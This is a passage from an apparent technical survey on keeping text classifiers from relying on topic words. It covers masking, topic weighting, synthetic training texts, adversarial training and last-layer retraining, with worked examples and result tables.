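Topic words are usually content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Function words, such as "the", "for" and "but", hold sentences together and occur in texts on any subject. In 2017, Stamatatos proposed text distortion, which keeps a language's most frequent words and replaces the letters of all others with asterisks.

A long list of frequent words will include some topic words. *POSNoise* (2020) therefore uses a fixed list of function words, stock phrases and other words with little content, and replaces topic-related words with their parts of speech. It leaves punctuation and unusual spellings unchanged because they may be part of a writer's style.

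| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The striker scored for Paris, but the referee ignored a foul. |
| Names masked | The striker scored for [name], but the referee ignored a foul. |
| Text distortion | `The ******* ****** for *****, but the ******* ******* a ****.` |
| Parts of speech | The [noun] [verb] for [name], but the [noun] [verb] a [noun]. |

Masking more words can lower accuracy. In Sundararajan and Woodard's experiment, masking common nouns lowered accuracy on new topics from 70.4% to 69.1%. On film reviews from a single website, it lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%. Common nouns reflect a writer's choice of words as well as the topic, so masking them also removes evidence of style. Wang concludes that proper nouns are the safest words to remove and that developers should test any other type of word on their own collection.

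The effect also depends on the classifier. According to the same survey, a 2026 method by Nini and colleagues that models each writer's grammar improved on all 12 collections when they masked content words as POSNoise does. Its score on film reviews rose from 0.751 to 0.831. Another option is to mask words only during training. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) does this with varying shares of the content words to test how well a model recognises authors after training with less topic information.

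Miralles-González and colleagues leave the content in place but try to make it uninformative. To decide whether one person wrote texts *t*₁ and *t*₂, they first have a language model paraphrase both in a neutral style. They then compute

score(*t*₂ | *t*₁) = log *P*(*t*₂ | *N*(*t*₂), *t*₁, *N*(*t*₁)),

where *N*(*t*) is the paraphrase of *t*. The paraphrase *N*(*t*₂) already gives the model the content of the second text. The score should therefore depend mainly on how well the style of *t*₁ helps the model to predict the wording of *t*₂.

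On a 2023 test with controlled topics, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.3%, compared with 63.9% for the best model trained on labelled authorship data. When topics could reveal the author, it scored 77.8%, below the best trained model's 81.4%. On the corresponding 2024 tests, it outscored the best trained model in both conditions. This version needs sample texts from the same collection for comparison, which the researchers consider unrealistic in practice.

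### What masking leaves behind

The sentence about Paris is still clearly about football after the name is masked. Masking can also leave traces of a source, such as those that let BERT recognise which outlets published Baly and colleagues' articles. Even function words can vary by topic. Wang cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic.

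In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of masking on native language identification, the task of recognising a writer's first language from texts in English. They trained a neural network on Reddit posts from forums about Europe, written by native speakers of ten languages. It was 52.5% accurate on other posts from these forums and 25.7% accurate on posts from unrelated forums, compared with 10% for guessing. The words most typical of each language group were mostly geographical, such as "finland" and "helsinki" for Finnish speakers.

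The researchers then masked the 20 words most strongly associated with each language in all the texts and trained a new classifier. Accuracy fell to 38.7% on the Europe forums and to 21.9% on the unrelated ones. Masking 200 lowered accuracy further, to 34.7% and 20.8%. Country names were therefore useful in unrelated forums too, probably because people often mention their own country. After the researchers masked 50 words per language, "eu", "uk" and "us" were still among the words the classifier attended to most.

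### Balancing topics across classes

Developers can keep every word in the texts but change how often each topic occurs in each class. If every topic is equally common in all classes, knowing the topic does not help to predict the label. Developers can discard texts from the larger combinations of topic and class, or give each text of topic *t* and class *y* the weight

weight = *P*(*t*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*t*, *y*),

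where *P*(*t*, *y*) is the share of all texts that have both.

Suppose a collection has 400 news reports and 100 reviews about sport, and 100 news reports and 400 reviews about health, so each topic and each class makes up half of it. A news report about sport gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625, and a review about sport gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. Each combination of topic and class then counts as much as 250 texts. Balancing the combinations by discarding texts instead would leave 100 of each, or 400 in total. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the weighted collection is as informative as about 640 unweighted texts.

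In Liu and colleagues' 2026 Bible experiment, classifiers trained on fully shared content scored 31.4 points higher on shared content than classifiers trained on translations with no passages in common. They scored 7.5 points lower where content identified the translation.

Weighting texts cannot balance topics across classes if a combination of topic and class has no texts. In Petrenz and Webber's training set, for example, every editorial was about defence. Balancing topics does not balance the names of authors and sources. Developers would have to balance those separately, which is impossible for a name that occurs in only one class.

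### Synthetic texts on missing topics

Roussinov and Sharoff filled such gaps with texts written by a language model. For each of their six genres, they trained a separate copy of T5, a model that converts one text into another, to reconstruct a document from ten keywords. They trained these copies only on the off-topic documents already in the classifier's training set. To produce texts on a new topic, they then gave the models keywords from unlabelled documents about it.

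A keyword should represent the topic rather than the particular document. The score of word *w* in document *D* is

score(*w*, *D*) = *n* × Σ_*t* *L*(*D*, *t*) × *L*(*w*, *t*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, and *L*(*D*, *t*) and *L*(*w*, *t*) are the topic model's scores for how strongly the document and the word belong to topic *t*. Suppose a document scores 0.8 for entertainment and 0.2 for travel. If "album" scores 0.9 for entertainment and occurs three times, its total is 3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.16. If "hotel" scores 0.9 for travel and occurs once, its total is 0.18. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring words.

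The generators for all the genres receive the same keywords, so the new topic becomes common in every class. For example, keywords from a review of a reggae album produced an encyclopedia entry about a singer, a question about a release date and another album review. Much of the writing was barely coherent, but the texts still improved the classifier.

Adding as many synthetic documents as there were originals raised RoBERTa's average F1 on the new topics by 6.0 points with 30 original documents per genre, 3.9 points with 100 and 2.9 points with 1,000. BERT gained between 3.1 and 5.3 points. The researchers also cite a rise from 57.6 to 73.0 on one topic. They did not report the effect on familiar topics.

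The change in score varied widely between topics. With 1,000 documents per genre, RoBERTa gained 16.8 points on software and 13.4 on sport, but its score fell on eight of the 25 topics, including by 5.3 points on business. Among the six topics on which the untreated classifier did best, five scores fell and one rose by 0.3 points. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually high score tends to be lower when measured again. The researchers suggest that synthetic texts help less when a topic occurs almost entirely in one genre, because the generators for the other genres have little to learn from.

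Their ablations show which parts of the method matter. The table gives RoBERTa's average F1 with 1,000 original documents per genre, except in the last row.

| Texts added per genre | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 78.8 |
| Synthetic texts without topic control | 79.0 |
| 1,000 synthetic texts, keywords from random off-topic documents | 78.6 |
| 10 synthetic texts on the new topic | 79.0 |
| 1,000 synthetic texts on the new topic | 81.7 |
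| 5,000 synthetic texts on the new topic | 81.5 |
| 1,000 synthetic texts on the new topic, no original documents | 78.6 |

Extra training text helped only if it was about the new topic and the classifier was also trained on the original documents. Shuffling the genre labels of the synthetic texts eliminated the gain. The generator worked best with about 10 to 20 keywords. With 100 or more, almost every content word was a keyword, so the generator learned only to fill in the function words.

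### Training against the topic

A classifier can also be trained on unaltered texts while a second network is used to penalise it for encoding their topics. In Kumar and colleagues' system, an encoder *h* converts a text into a list of numbers, a classifier *c* predicts the label from that list, and an adversary *a* predicts the text's topics from the same list. The encoder and classifier are first trained in the ordinary way, and then training alternates between two steps.

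1. The encoder stays fixed while the adversary learns to predict the topics *t*ᵢ of each text *x*ᵢ:

   minimise over *a*: (1/*N*) Σ CE(*a*(*h*(*x*ᵢ)), *t*ᵢ).

2. The adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier learn to predict the label *y*ᵢ and make the adversary's answer uninformative:

   minimise over *c* and *h*: (1/*N*) Σ [CE(*c*(*h*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + CE(*a*(*h*(*x*ᵢ)), *U*)].

CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when a prediction matches its target, and *U* gives every topic the same probability. The encoder still encoded the topics, but in a different form, so the adversary could predict them again after retraining. The researchers therefore trained a new adversary in each round, kept the old ones, and trained the encoder against adversaries picked at random from the whole pool.

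Because they had no topic labels, they measured how strongly each word was associated with each native language and used these associations to estimate a distribution over "topics", with one topic per language. They compared this with an ordinary topic model and with gradient reversal, a common alternative that trains the encoder and a single adversary at the same time. Besides Reddit posts, they used essays from an English test, leaving out one essay question at a time.

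| Training method | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Adversaries, word associations | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Adversaries, topic model | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

On the essays, the best adversarial method gained 2.1 points on new questions with almost no offsetting loss. On Reddit, it lost accuracy in both types of forum. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their model generalises better, but on Reddit this is true only compared with the other remedies.

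The method reduced reliance on the suspected words. Masking the top 20 words per language in the test posts from the Europe forums lowered accuracy by 10.1 points with this method, compared with 19.7 points after ordinary training. But because the "topics" consisted of any words associated with a language, the adversaries also penalised words that were real evidence.

The two goals conflict whenever topic and label are strongly associated. If every editorial is about defence and no other text is, a representation that reveals the genre must also reveal the topic. Like weighting, this method therefore needs collections in which different classes share topics.

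### A separate model for names

*Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng et al., 2022) addresses how the association between names and fake news changes over time. In its data from the Chinese social network Weibo, 97% of the 29 posts from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump were real, but only 33% of the 144 posts from 2018 were. All eight earlier posts about Lionel Messi were real, while 89% of the 95 later ones were fake.

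They treat names as affecting the prediction in two ways, directly and through the content of the whole item. During training, one model sees only the names and produces a score *r*_*E*, while the actual detector sees the whole text and produces a score *r*_*P*. The combined probability that an item is fake is

*ŷ* = σ(α*r*_*P* + (1 − α)*r*_*E*),

where σ is the logistic function and α was 0.8. Training minimises

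*L* = CE(*ŷ*, *y*) + β × CE(σ(*r*_*E*), *y*),

with β = 0.2. The second term makes the names-only model learn the associations between names and labels. Once it accounts for them, the detector has less reason to learn them too, just as "keith" took weight from "atheists". After training, the researchers discard the names-only model and use σ(*r*_*P*) alone.

Suppose the names-only model gives a fake item about Messi *r*_*E* = −3, because earlier items about him were real, and the detector gives it *r*_*P* = 0.5. The combined score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, a 45% probability of being fake. Without the names-only model, the probability is 62%. However, the detector's input still includes the names, and nothing prevents it from using them.

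On items from 2018, the method raised macro F1 for all five detectors. The gains were 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo, where BERT rose from 0.760 to 0.771, and 0.1 to 1.1 points on English celebrity news. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the English articles being longer, which gives a detector more evidence besides names. On ten months of data from a working system in 2021, macro F1 rose by 0.6% to 2.6% of its previous value.

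These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose settings such as α using other labelled items from 2018, which would not exist when developers first release a detector. Their method also deletes or masks random words and names during training, and they did not measure the effect of this step separately. They also did not test the detectors on unshifted data, so we don't know how much the method reduces performance there, if at all.

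### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

A neural network may represent the right evidence but give too much weight to a spurious feature in its last layer. In that case, developers can keep the rest of the network and retrain only the last layer on balanced data. They group the training texts by label and by whether they contain the suspected feature, then draw the same number of texts from each group.

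Suppose 100 toxic and 300 harmless comments mention a religion, and 900 toxic and 8,700 harmless ones do not. Taking 100 comments from each of the four groups makes the mention uninformative. The new weights *w* minimise

(1/|*B*|) Σ log(1 + e^(−*y* × *w*·*h*(*x*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²,

where *B* is the balanced set, *h*(*x*) is the fixed representation of text *x*, and *y* is 1 for toxic and −1 for harmless. This is logistic regression with a squared penalty.

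Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from patterns that UNMASK had found in toxic comments, so they needed no labels for the people mentioned. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of two labels and eight identity groups. The table compares retraining with two other methods. During training, product of experts combines the classifier with a simple model of the spurious patterns, much like the names-only model of Zhu and colleagues. LEACE erases the directions in the representation that correspond to the patterns.

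| Method | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with BERT using hand-labelled groups, so the automatically found patterns worked at least as well. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Groups based on the ten insults with the highest pointwise mutual information raised worst-group accuracy only to 64.8%.

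The methods ranked differently on sentence pairs. Retraining the last layer lowered BERT's score on ordinary pairs by 3.4 points without making it more robust, and LEACE lowered the score by about 15 points. A weighted version of product of experts raised the score by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set with many pairs in which the two sentences share words but one does not follow from the other. It lowered the score on ordinary pairs by at most 1.2 points.

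Average scores can also hide a trade-off between errors. With product of experts, using UNMASK's patterns instead of the list of insults led the classifier to wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about each of the eight groups, but also to miss more toxic comments about each group.

UNMASK cannot detect a topic in general, because a short piece of code cannot express one. To balance topics in this way, developers need topic labels, for example from a topic model, and texts in every group. This remedy therefore does not work for a name that occurs in only one class.

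### When a topic word is real evidence

Masking topic words can be harmful when the classes are topics. Mahabal, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Text Classification with Few Examples using Controlled Generalization*, trained classifiers on small samples of the 20 Newsgroups data. One sample of 320 posts had only 18 from the space group. To make better use of these 18 posts, the researchers looked for words that occur on web pages together with the same terms, such as "Saturn V", a rocket. The table shows how often some of these words occur.

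| Word | Training: space group | Training: other groups | Test: space group | Test: other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocket | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| shuttle | 2 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| payload | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| space station | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| kennedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Of the 18 occurrences of "shuttle" in the test posts, 15 are in the space group, which makes up only about 5% of all posts. If "shuttle" is the only clue in a post, the probability that the post is from the space group is about 83%. Masking common nouns would remove that clue and lower the probability to about 5%. "Payload" did not occur in the training sample, but a classifier that treats it like "rocket" can still use it correctly.

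"Kennedy" occurred only once in the training sample, in the space group, so it looked as reliable as "shuttle". But four of its five test occurrences were in other groups. Mahabal and colleagues excluded it because its association with "Saturn V" was too weak. A filter for this classifier should remove some names but keep topic words. The researchers note that the link between "rocket" and "space station" would be useless for classifying spam or sentiment.

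### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends on which associations will change in use and whether the training collection has the texts a remedy needs.

| Expected change | Remedy to try | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New authors, sources or page formats | strip metadata and mask names | a program that finds most names |
| New events involving familiar people | mask names or train a separate model for them | labelled texts from a later period to choose settings |
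| A different mixture of familiar topics | weight the texts or retrain the last layer on balanced groups | topic labels and texts in every combination |
| Topics missing from some classes | add synthetic texts | unlabelled texts on the new topics |
| No change in authors, sources or topics | none | a grouped or time-based split to check this expectation |

For a language model that classifies from examples in its prompt, developers can also try an instruction to ignore topic.

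Whether a remedy improves overall accuracy also depends on how common shifted texts are. If it gains *G* points on shifted texts and loses *C* points on unshifted ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of shifted texts exceeds *C* / (*C* + *G*). This threshold is 5.4 / (5.4 + 11.7), or about 32%, for the cleaned newsgroup posts and about 19% for the balanced Bible translations. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so developers who particularly want to avoid flagging harmless comments about a minority may accept a remedy at a lower share.

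Developers should test each candidate remedy on groups that they did not use to choose its settings. They should test the untreated classifier too, because it was more accurate than every remedy tried on the Reddit posts that Kumar and colleagues studied.
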